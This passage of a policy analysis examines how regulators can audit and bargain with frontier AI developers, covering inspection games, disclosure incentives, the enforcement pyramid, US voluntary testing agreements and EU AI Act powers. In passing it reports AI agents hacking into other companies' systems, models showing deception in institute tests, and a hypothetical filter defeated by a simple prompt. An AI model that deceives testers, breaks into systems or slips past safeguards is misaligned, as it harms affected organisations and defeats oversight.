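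That overall chance is the probability of an audit multiplied by the probability that an audit detects the cheating. With good access, an auditor who can read the test logs and interview staff might detect it 80 percent of the time, so the regulator needs to audit with probability 0.25. With poor access, say a few days of querying the model, detection might fall to 25 percent, and the regulator would need to audit with probability 0.8.

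Access, audit frequency and fines can therefore substitute for one another. A developer that resists deep access could offer more frequent audits instead, and a regulator with few auditors could ask for a higher fine. If the fine doubles to 400, the auditor with poor access needs to come only 40 percent of the time. But if audits detect less than 20 percent of cheating, a fine of 200 doesn't deter it even when the regulator audits every time. The pending AI Kill Switch Act would also cap fines at $20 million a day. At that rate, defying an order for as long as the June suspension lasted would cost $360 million, a small sum for a company valued near $1 trillion.

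The calculation also assumes that the regulator will keep auditing at the stated rate. Audits cost money, and a regulator who believes that fines already deter cheating has little reason to pay for them. Economists study this problem in inspection games, where neither side can commit in advance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" in these games. A larger penalty makes the inspector inspect less, while the rate of compliance depends only on the inspector's own costs and benefits. In the example, doubling the fine would halve the audits and leave the amount of cheating unchanged. In laboratory experiments, inspectors do inspect less when punishments rise, but offenders respond to the punishment more than the theory predicts, so higher fines may still reduce cheating in practice.

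A regulator can escape the paradox by announcing its audit policy and sticking to it. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor who checks whether a company has removed a person's data from a trained model. The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, knowing that thorough removal makes the model perform worse. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, each of which may miss a violation. Regulation is more cost-effective when the auditor announces the number of tests beforehand than when the company has to guess, because the company adjusts to a commitment it can see. Both sides gained in the paper's simulations. The result covers only data deletion, for which tests are better defined than they are for dangerous capabilities. Theorists have made less progress on cases where the auditor has poor access. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026)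 derives efficient audit policies but leaves noisy or partial verification, and richer sets of penalties, as open problems.

### Auditing a firm that knows more

Fines and audits deal with a developer that breaks a known rule, but often the regulator does not know what rule to set, because only the developer knows how capable its model is or how much a safeguard costs. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this as a mechanism design problem. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people with private information will act on it as the designer wants. Here the regulator is the designer, and the companies that provide models hold the private information.

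*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984), by David Baron and David Besanko, analyses how a regulator should use audits when it sets a monopoly's prices according to the costs the firm reports. The firm gains by overstating its costs, since high reported costs justify high prices. After production, the regulator can pay for an audit, which gives an imperfect measure of the firm's actual costs. The best policy is to audit firms that report high costs and penalise them if the audited costs turn out low. Reports of low costs need no audit, since a firm gains nothing by understating its costs.

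For AI, this means that audits should concentrate on reports that a model poses no serious risk, because a developer usually gains by understating danger. Concentrating audits on companies that have just admitted to a problem would punish candour, though officials may be tempted to do it. Investigating an admitted problem still makes sense as a way to fix it. The analogy is imperfect, because a developer may also exaggerate what its model can do to impress customers and investors. The policy also requires the regulator to commit to paying for audits that find nothing, since the reassuring reports will be mostly true if the policy works.

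### Why silence looks suspicious

One might expect a developer with good results to show them without an audit. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) explain why sellers with good news should reveal it and why buyers should then distrust sellers who stay silent.

Suppose that developers' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can prove its score. If officials assumed that a developer that didn't publish its score was average, at 50, every developer above 50 would publish. Officials would then realise that the rest averaged 25, so developers between 25 and 50 would publish too. This would continue until only the developer with the worst score had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked perfectly,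 a regulator would not need the power to compel disclosure.

Unravelling often fails, for reasons that apply strongly to AI. It requires the developer to be able to prove its result, and a company's statement that its internal tests went well is not proof. Disclosure must also do little harm. A developer may keep a good result private because the details would help competitors or attackers, and officials cannot tell this motive from a bad score. Unravelling also fails when officials do not know whether the developer has a result. A company that never ran a test can truthfully say it has nothing to report, and officials cannot tell it apart from a company hiding a bad result.

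A legal duty to run a particular test would therefore matter even without a duty to publish the result. Officials would know that every developer had a score, so they could again draw conclusions from a developer's silence. Without a duty to test, a regulator that treats silence as a sign of guilt gives developers a reason not to look for dangers.

Being able to prove good news can also hurt a party. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game between an attacker and a defender who may be strong or weak. An AI system that helps the defender knows which, and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the system reveals this and the attacker stays away. But the attacker can then infer from silence that the defender is weak. Averaged over both cases, the defender can do worse than with no such system, and the paper notes that a commitment to reveal nothing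 would remove the harm. A developer that is unsure how its next model will score has a similar reason to adopt a blanket confidentiality policy now, before anyone can read its silence as an admission of a poor result.

Publication terms raise the same issue. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of assessors who work inside AI companies, describes options from complete secrecy to detailed public reports. It suggests that less disclosure may make developers more willing to host assessors, but that outsiders then cannot judge the findings and put no pressure on the company to act on them. One option is an exit clause that lets the developer block publication but still makes the assessment's purpose and dates public. If most developers published, readers would probably assume that a blocked report was unfavorable, so the clause would keep the details private without protecting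 the company's reputation.

### Why developers withhold what regulators could use

Disclosure to a regulator can earn trust, but it also gives the regulator material it can use to justify an order. In June 2026, officials used Anthropic's own warnings against the company. A competitor that had said less about its model would have given them less to quote.

Repeated dealings make developers even more cautious. A company that shows it can block a class of attacks cheaply may find that the regulator expects the same from every later model. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A standard example is factory managers who held back production because a good year raised the next year's target. An AI developer might likewise avoid showing how quickly it could repair a safeguard, or how little an extra month of testing would cost.

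The freedom-of-information exemption in the AI Kill Switch Act would keep companies' submissions from competitors and journalists, but it would not stop officials from using them. If a regulator promised never to act on voluntary disclosures, it would have to ignore evidence of real danger. It seems more workable to promise that officials may use what a developer volunteers to require a repair or stop a model, but not to fine the developer for the flaw it reported. The developer would still risk losing revenue, but it would no longer be worse off than a company that hid the same flaw and was caught.

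### Why the threat of full shutdown can be weak

A regulator that cannot get information by making promises may turn to threats. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a bargainer can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless the other side would benefit from carrying it out when the moment came. Game theorists call a threat credible only if it passes this test.

Suppose the regulator's payoff from leaving a flawed model in service is 40, because hospitals, banks and government agencies use it and the flaw seems minor, while its payoff from a shutdown is 30. The developer can then expect the regulator to back down, since carrying out the threat would leave the regulator 10 worse off. If officials discover that the flaw is serious and the payoff from leaving the model in service falls to 10, the same threat becomes credible, even though the developer would lose no more from a shutdown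 than before.

The developer needs to know how dangerous officials think the model is. Sharing their evidence with the company makes the officials' threat more believable as well as fairer. If they keep the evidence secret, they may be able to prove they are serious only by carrying out the threat. Doing so can benefit them later even if it leaves them worse off at the time, because it changes what other developers expect, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests.

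A regulator's threat to stop a model is most credible before release, when nobody depends on the model and the regulator loses little by blocking it. But that is also when the regulator has the least evidence from actual use. After release, each customer who builds the model into a product makes a shutdown harder to order, so a developer gains bargaining power by releasing early and widely.

### The enforcement pyramid

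In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite observed that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will seldom dare to use it, and that companies know this. To remedy such weak threats, they recommended a pyramid of sanctions. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases should end. The higher levels are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its permanent withdrawal.

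The regulator starts with the mildest measure and moves to harsher ones only if the company does not cooperate. If the company returns to compliance, the regulator returns to milder measures. Each step is small enough that the company can believe the regulator will take it. The most drastic sanction still matters because it gives the company a reason to settle before the regulator reaches it. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators could be gentler in most cases because they had a severe power in reserve.

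For AI, milder measures such as throttling could fill the steps between a warning and a shutdown. They hurt customers less, so the regulator loses less by ordering them and the developer has more reason to take the threat seriously. Ayres and Braithwaite also discussed enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and the government approves and enforces them. A developer's published safety policy could become binding in this way.

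The pyramid works best when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, when the regulator can tell cooperation from delay, and when there is time to escalate. A stalling company can use each step to gain a few more weeks. If a model might cause irreversible harm within days, officials cannot begin with persuasion and wait. Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme has no rule for when the danger justifies going straight to the top, and that question has become a dispute of its own. In June 2026 officials went from a telephone call to a worldwide licence requirement on the same day, skipping nearly every step in between.

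### Promises that bind both sides

A negotiated reinstatement requires each side to give something before it can be sure of getting anything back. Once the developer has revealed weaknesses and lent its staff, the regulator could use what it has learned to impose a new order or demand more. The developer, in turn, could cut its cooperation to the minimum once the regulator lets the model return. If neither side can bind itself to keep its promises, both will hold back and may miss a deal that would have left them better off.

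This problem lowers the value of the first illustrative deal, which left the developer with 70 after concessions worth 30. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the regulator will take the concessions and suspend the model again anyway. A second suspension would leave the developer with its no-deal outcome of 20 minus the 30 it had already given away, so the deal is now worth only 50 to it on average. To make up for the risk, the developer will ask to concede less or will deliver its concessions slowly. A regulator that could rule out an arbitrary second suspension would therefore get more from the deal.

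The settlement of June 2026 bound the two sides unequally, since Lutnick could reimpose the controls but Anthropic gained no comparable remedy against a second unexplained order. A statute could provide one by specifying what the government must find before it issues an order, what the developer must do to have it lifted, and how soon a court must hear an appeal. These provisions would help the regulator as well as industry, because a developer will concede more in exchange for a permission that the government cannot revoke arbitrarily.

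Even without a statute, the parties can get some protection by trading small concessions one at a time. The partial return of Mythos 5 came four days before the full reinstatement, so each side could see whether the other did what it had agreed to do before conceding more. A regulator that expects to deal with the same few companies for years also has a reason to protect its reputation, though a minister who expects to leave office soon may not care much about it.

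Commitment can also make agreement harder. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein consider what would happen if one bargainer could commit to holding out for a certain share. The other could do no better than commit to holding out for the rest, and almost any division could result. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that bargainers can often make such commitments, but public ultimatums come close. An official who has announced that a model will return to service only if nobody can jailbreak it, or an executive who has called the flaw trivial, will find it embarrassing to accept the compromise that both would have preferred in private.

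### Formal models of AI regulation

Several groups have built mathematical models of AI regulation. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied two companies that develop a product in turn. A general-purpose developer builds a model to some level of safety, and a specialist, such as a maker of medical software, can then raise that level. Each company pays for its own contribution, at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue in a proportion they bargain over beforehand. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one company or both.

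A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. In the simplest version of the model, the companies split revenue equally and all the constants in the equations are 1. Without regulation, the developer builds safety up to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.38, which is below the level the product already reaches, the developer stops investing in safety because the specialist must meet the minimum anyway. The specialist then does all the safety work and stops at 0.38. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38, and the developer's profit rises slightly. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum has this effect whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

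The opposite can also happen. If the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.50 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third, from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the requirement, the companies could agree on these levels, but the specialist moves last and would cut its contribution once the developer had made its own. The law prevents this by making the specialist's commitment binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

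The model supports placing duties on companies that train AI models as well as on those that adapt them. It is much less useful for understanding audits and shutdowns, because it assumes that the regulator announces a minimum safety level and takes no further part, that every violation brings a strict penalty, and that customers always reward safety. A developer would face different incentives if it could hide a violation or if its customers preferred a less restricted AI model.

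Other researchers do not assume that the regulator does its job. They use evolutionary game theory, in which members of large groups gradually copy the strategies that earn more. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to spend money on effective enforcement. Safe development and user trust emerge only if regulators have a reason to enforce the rules. Governments can give them one by rewarding regulators that do well, which produces some trust if the system is not too risky for users. Alternatively, users can refuse to trust AI systems when regulators are ineffective, which works if enforcement is not too expensive.

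Users would have to know how well regulators perform, and *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to the model to provide that information. Commentators can put effort into investigating or just guess. When they always investigate developers and report accurately, developers make safe products even though regulators do nothing, because users avoid the unsafe ones. When commentators report accurately on regulators instead, enforcement, safe development and trust persist together under a wide range of conditions. All three fail when enforcement costs the regulator more than it gains from people using AI and when even unsafe products benefit their users a little. If commentators gain little from being right and lose little from being wrong, honest reporting collapses and unsafe development spreads.

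These findings matter when the government withholds its evidence for a shutdown, as it did in June 2026. Neither users nor journalists can then tell a competent regulator from a careless one, and the public pressure that keeps the modelled regulators honest disappears. But the details of the model fit frontier AI poorly. Balabanova and colleagues simulated 100 developers and 100 regulators who imitate their more successful peers, whereas only a few companies train the most capable models and a national government has no peers at home to imitate. *Trust or Check?* (2026) criticises earlier models of this kind for treating each encounter between user and developer as a single event, and studies repeated dealings in which trust means checking less often. Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the users, developers and regulators, as did *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025),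 but a chatbot's choices in a game described to it are weak evidence of what a ministry would do.

No one has measured the payoffs in any of these models. Balabanova and colleagues acknowledge that clear data on the effects of different regulatory mechanisms do not yet exist, and offer their model as a way to compare mechanisms in the meantime. The models can show which conditions matter and the direction of their effects, but not how large a fine should be or how many days of access a regulator should demand. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) relies mainly on Nash's solution, but notes that real bargaining may not follow it and that the analysis leaves out the safety risks of more capable models. Bargaining theory also cannot identify a fair deal. Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has little to do with what a just agreement would be. An equal split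 between a company and a regulator may be bad for users who had no part in the negotiation.

The models also assume that safe and unsafe conduct can be told apart with enough effort, but Anthropic and the government could not agree on whether Amazon's report described a danger.

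## The case for access by voluntary agreement

According to Anthropic, US and British government specialists attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards, with the company's permission, before the model's launch in June 2026. Most government testing of frontier models in the two countries also depends on the developer's consent, and the public institute that examines a model has no power over what the developer does next.

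The Trump administration has extended this arrangement rather than replace it with licences. In its June 2026 executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

### Why supporters prefer agreements to rules

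Agreements are quick to make and to change. The US testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. As MeriTalk reports, the centre later renegotiated both to suit the new administration, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the centre's parent body, says its staff drafted the agreements "with the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". Congress moves more slowly, and by late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act had spent four months in committee.

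A law would also have to specify what to test, and the science is unsettled. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, gave an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If an agent has to book a flight, older methods check only whether it booked the right one, and miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Kapoor said there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Under an agreement, the two sides can try a new test next month, while a regulator might have to keep using the test that lawmakers chose.

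Supporters also expect developers to be more candid with a tester that cannot punish them. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards lets the tester see the worst it can do. A regulator could use that as grounds for an order, so the developer would have a reason to hand over as little as the law allowed. NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply such models, although no statute requires it. This is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, because nobody has compared this with what the same companies would give a regulator that could demand access.

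The third argument is that voluntary agreements make better use of scarce experts. Few people can judge whether a model gives real help to someone attacking a power grid, and most of those who can work for the developers or for intelligence agencies. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government, so a developer doesn't have to explain the same model to several departments. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations, and the centre's staff can spend their time on tests instead of hearings and appeals. Chris Fall, who was the centre's director in May, said the new agreements "help us scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment".

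Few supporters claim that agreements will always be enough. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls a voluntary framework "a workable starting point". Several companies that cooperate voluntarily also want legislation. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI wants Congress to set one national standard that overrides state laws, and that Anthropic wants mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases.

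### What the testing agreements provide

The American agreements cover evaluation of models before release, further assessment afterward, and joint research. They also allow tests in classified facilities, where evaluators can use secret information, such as how foreign hackers work.

The findings go first to the developer, which decides what to change. NIST calls these changes "voluntary product improvements". Government experts discuss the findings in the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes from agencies concerned with AI and national security. The public may learn nothing about the findings. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

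UK AISI's agreements follow a similar pattern. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes on the same day, and the British one was deliberately broader in scope. UK AISI also publishes some of its results. 高 reports that shortly before the White House met AI companies in August 2026, the institute publicly warned that leading models had shown deception and autonomous attacks in its tests.

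### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export-control letter to Anthropic. He had planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the delay to objections from prominent technology executives. The law firm Slaughter and May reports in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) that the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 to meet industry's concerns.

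Under the order, agencies first develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's wording, trusted partners get the model before the public does, so a developer that followed every stage might wait longer than a month to release it publicly, though many news reports describe the access period as 30 days before public release.

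The order covers models based only on their hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it, though the testing centre could still examine that model under its own agreements.

Section 3 of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and creates no right to sue. An agency could therefore still issue an order under another law against a developer that had followed the whole voluntary process, and the developer could not claim that its cooperation protected it.

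### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* cites an early July Financial Times report of talks with AI companies about benchmarks, timelines and who could use advanced models in the United States and abroad. The White House considered the framework final by the start of August and presented it to the companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that those present agreed to it, although according to 高, some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

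Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework, citing people briefed on it. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the government's 30 days, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several agencies would review the model, with no single office in charge. They asked companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems.

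The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that open models strengthen competition and defensive security. But if someone finds a danger after release, nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model. Testing before release therefore matters most for the models the framework excludes.

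The White House kept the document private, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that officials did not have to broadcast everything that was unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the document still unpublished on 10 September. There is some justification for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to score below the threshold. Secrecy about ordinary procedure, such as which agencies take part, is harder to justify. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

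### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Trump announced a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

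The one-page accord calls for four layers of control in each company:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the safeguards operate as intended.
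- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from both sets of reviewers.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which lawmakers might later turn into binding rules.

The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its reported terms do not give the government access to any model or require a company to shut one down. They also do not specify who picks the auditor, what the auditor may inspect, or whether anyone outside the company sees the result. According to the Associated Press, by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor what the companies did.

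A company that lies about keeping a public promise can still face legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that Trump created on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. To act against a company, the FTC would have to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It could not penalise a company merely for falling short of the accord.

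Even those who welcomed the accord reacted to it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, the White House adviser, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility". The accord gives boards and outside auditors a role that the testing agreements do not, but its value as a check depends on details that the companies have yet to settle.

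### A tester that cannot block a release

If CAISI's successor, CAISSI, found a serious flaw three days before a launch, it could tell the developer and warn other agencies, but it could do nothing more if the developer released the model anyway. The centre also depends on developers to invite it. The Congressional Research Service identified gaps in the executive order's approach if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

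Supporters can reply that a handful of agreements covers most of the companies building the most capable models, because there are so few of them. A warning from a respected tester also matters to a company that could lose customers and investors, and another agency may be able to act on the findings. In June 2026, CAISI had no power to reinstate Anthropic's models, but its tests of the new safeguards helped the Commerce Department decide to reinstate them.

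But that example weakens the argument from candour, because CAISSI and the export-control bureau that suspended Anthropic's models belong to the same department. A developer that shows the centre an unprotected model now has to consider whether the results will reach officials who can take the model off the market. An agreement could forbid using the results that way, and the executive order allows for limits on "use" and disclosure. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials accepted such a limit. If they did, and the limit has no exception for emergencies, the testers could learn of a danger that nobody in government is free to act on.

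### Promises that a company can withdraw

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which all signed the White House accord two years later. Each company promised to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The promise had no exception for a company whose rivals were catching up. But each company set its own threshold, and no authority could penalise a breach.

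Anthropic had made a similar pledge in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is reasonable to defend on the grounds that if one careful company stops while others continue, less careful companies may end up with the most capable models. Anthropic also changed its policy openly and added regular risk reports. But a company has the most reason to take risks when its rivals are close and competition is strongest, and a pledge that lapses then gives the public little protection when it most needs it. The concern about less careful companies is a better argument for rules that bind every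 company at once.

An access agreement is easier to keep than a pledge to pause. Lending a model to testers for a few weeks disrupts a developer's work much less than halting its research, and competitors can accept the same delay. The agreements of 2024 continued after a change of president, though with new terms. Anthropic's revision is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a company to shut down its own model than against relying on it to admit testers.

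### The testing centre's independence

An agreement is only as useful as the institute that carries out the tests. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISSI's director was fired in April within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

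Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass a favoured company. The arrangement could also harm a company that had fallen out with the president, as Anthropic had.

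Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more of both. The centre may also have little independence to lose, because it has a tiny budget and no permanent head, and it relies on developers for access and on other agencies for expertise.

Publication would help outsiders judge whether political pressure had affected the results, but the Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The halt may not have been complete at first, since NIST's page for the centre still featured in November an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. If the centre published its criticism of foreign models but kept its findings on American ones private, it would be hard to distinguish from a trade promoter. CAISI's official duties already include guarding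 American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Supporters of voluntary access can also support reforming CAISI. A government could give its director a fixed term, increase its budget and require it to publish summaries without giving it power over developers. But a regulator created by statute usually has some of these protections from the start, whereas the administration could change CAISI's reporting line with a request.

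### Are the agreements still voluntary?

Commerce's letter of 12 June changed what developers could expect if they refused to cooperate. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result to Yicai as a system of "soft compliance". She said once the White House decides a model is a national security risk, the company has no real room to refuse. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later supports her view.

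The pressure began before June. Whitford (2026) wrote in May, in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, that the administration was using federal contracts to influence developers. Still, all five companies with announced testing agreements had signed before the letter, and the executives who got the review period cut to 30 days in May were clearly able to bargain. Even in September, Microsoft was able to attend the accord's signing without joining. However, Nadella was declining a page of general promises, which is easier than refusing to let the NSA test a new model.

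Companies also have commercial reasons to cooperate. Slaughter and May suggests that early participants may influence any later mandatory rules, and that customers may prefer a supplier whose models the government has reviewed. It adds that taking part does not guarantee protection from government intervention. Anthropic, for example, had cooperated for nearly two years when it lost its models for 18 days.

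An agreement made under threat can still be useful. The enforcement pyramid works partly because companies know that regulators can move from persuasion to penalties. But companies also need to know what conduct will be penalized. In August, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's models, and called for clear public rules instead of changing directives. Without such rules, a developer cannot tell how much cooperation is enough, so it may concede more than safety requires, or share less in case officials use the information against it.

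Cooperation since June is therefore weak evidence of whether voluntary access works on its own. A better test would be whether competitors still accepted reviews after a leading developer had refused one without penalty.

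## The case for continuing supervision by law: the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to fine developers that refuse to let its examiners test a model. The Commission's AI Office handles these cases. CAISI and UK AISI can only ask for access.

The Act's strictest duties cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of these models must look for weaknesses in them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and developers have extra time to make older models comply.

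### From a question to a fine

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, plus any other information needed to assess compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

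Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, "including source code".

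In July 2026, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 set out what this access may include. Examiners may get access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and may be able to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may also get every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging of what the examiners do, which keeps the test questions secret. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could argue that a particular test does not require the weights.

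Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article sets no specific test of danger for this last step, only the general condition that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so the developer could go on running the model elsewhere.

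Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for intentional or negligent violations, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Joel Christoph calculates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 applies the same 3 percent limit to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a limit of 1 percent for those violations.

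### Where the law makes room for negotiation

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it requests information, access or measures, but the developer has no right to one. However, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls less formal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers when those dialogues are not enough.

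During the dialogue before a request for measures, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make those commitments legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a model in Europe, and a company that builds hospital software on it complains to the AI Office that the model will write working attack code for anyone who asks. Businesses that build on a model have a legal right to make such complaints. The Office writes to the developer under Article 91, asking it to provide its hacking tests and describe its safeguards within four weeks.

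The developer replies that its tests found no unusual danger, but it ran them only with the safeguards on. Officials discuss the internal testing with the developer and are not satisfied. The Commission then adopts a decision under Article 92 that gives its experts 30 days of access to the weights and to a version of the model without safeguards. A refusal could cost the developer up to €600 million.

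The experts find that a simple prompt defeats the filter and that the unfiltered model speeds up attacks on hospital systems. These findings raise the serious concern the Commission needs before it can ask for mitigation, and it could also consider having the model withdrawn. In a second dialogue, the developer offers a new filter and monthly reports on misuse. Officials want the model's coding tools switched off until outside testers have approved the filter. The developer agrees, provided the rest of the model stays on sale. The Commission makes these terms binding and closes the matter.

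Christoph compares this procedure with EU competition law, in which a company can offer remedies to end an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the law. In the example, the developer keeps its European customers, and the Commission gets a repair it can enforce sooner than it would by defending a fine in court.

The deal also binds the Commission to some extent. Under the July regulation, it can reopen proceedings for a fine if the developer breaks its commitments, the measures do not work, the company gave incomplete or misleading information, or the risks change significantly. These are examples, so the Commission could rely on other grounds. Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department was similar on this point, since Lutnick could reimpose controls if circumstances changed. The European developer is better protected mainly because it has more procedural rights when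 the regulator changes its mind.

The structured dialogue does not solve the problem of candour, because nothing in Articles 91 to 93 stops the Commission from using what a company reveals in talks as evidence against it. Developers also cannot use talks to delay until the deadline for a fine has passed. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

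### The developer's rights and the courts

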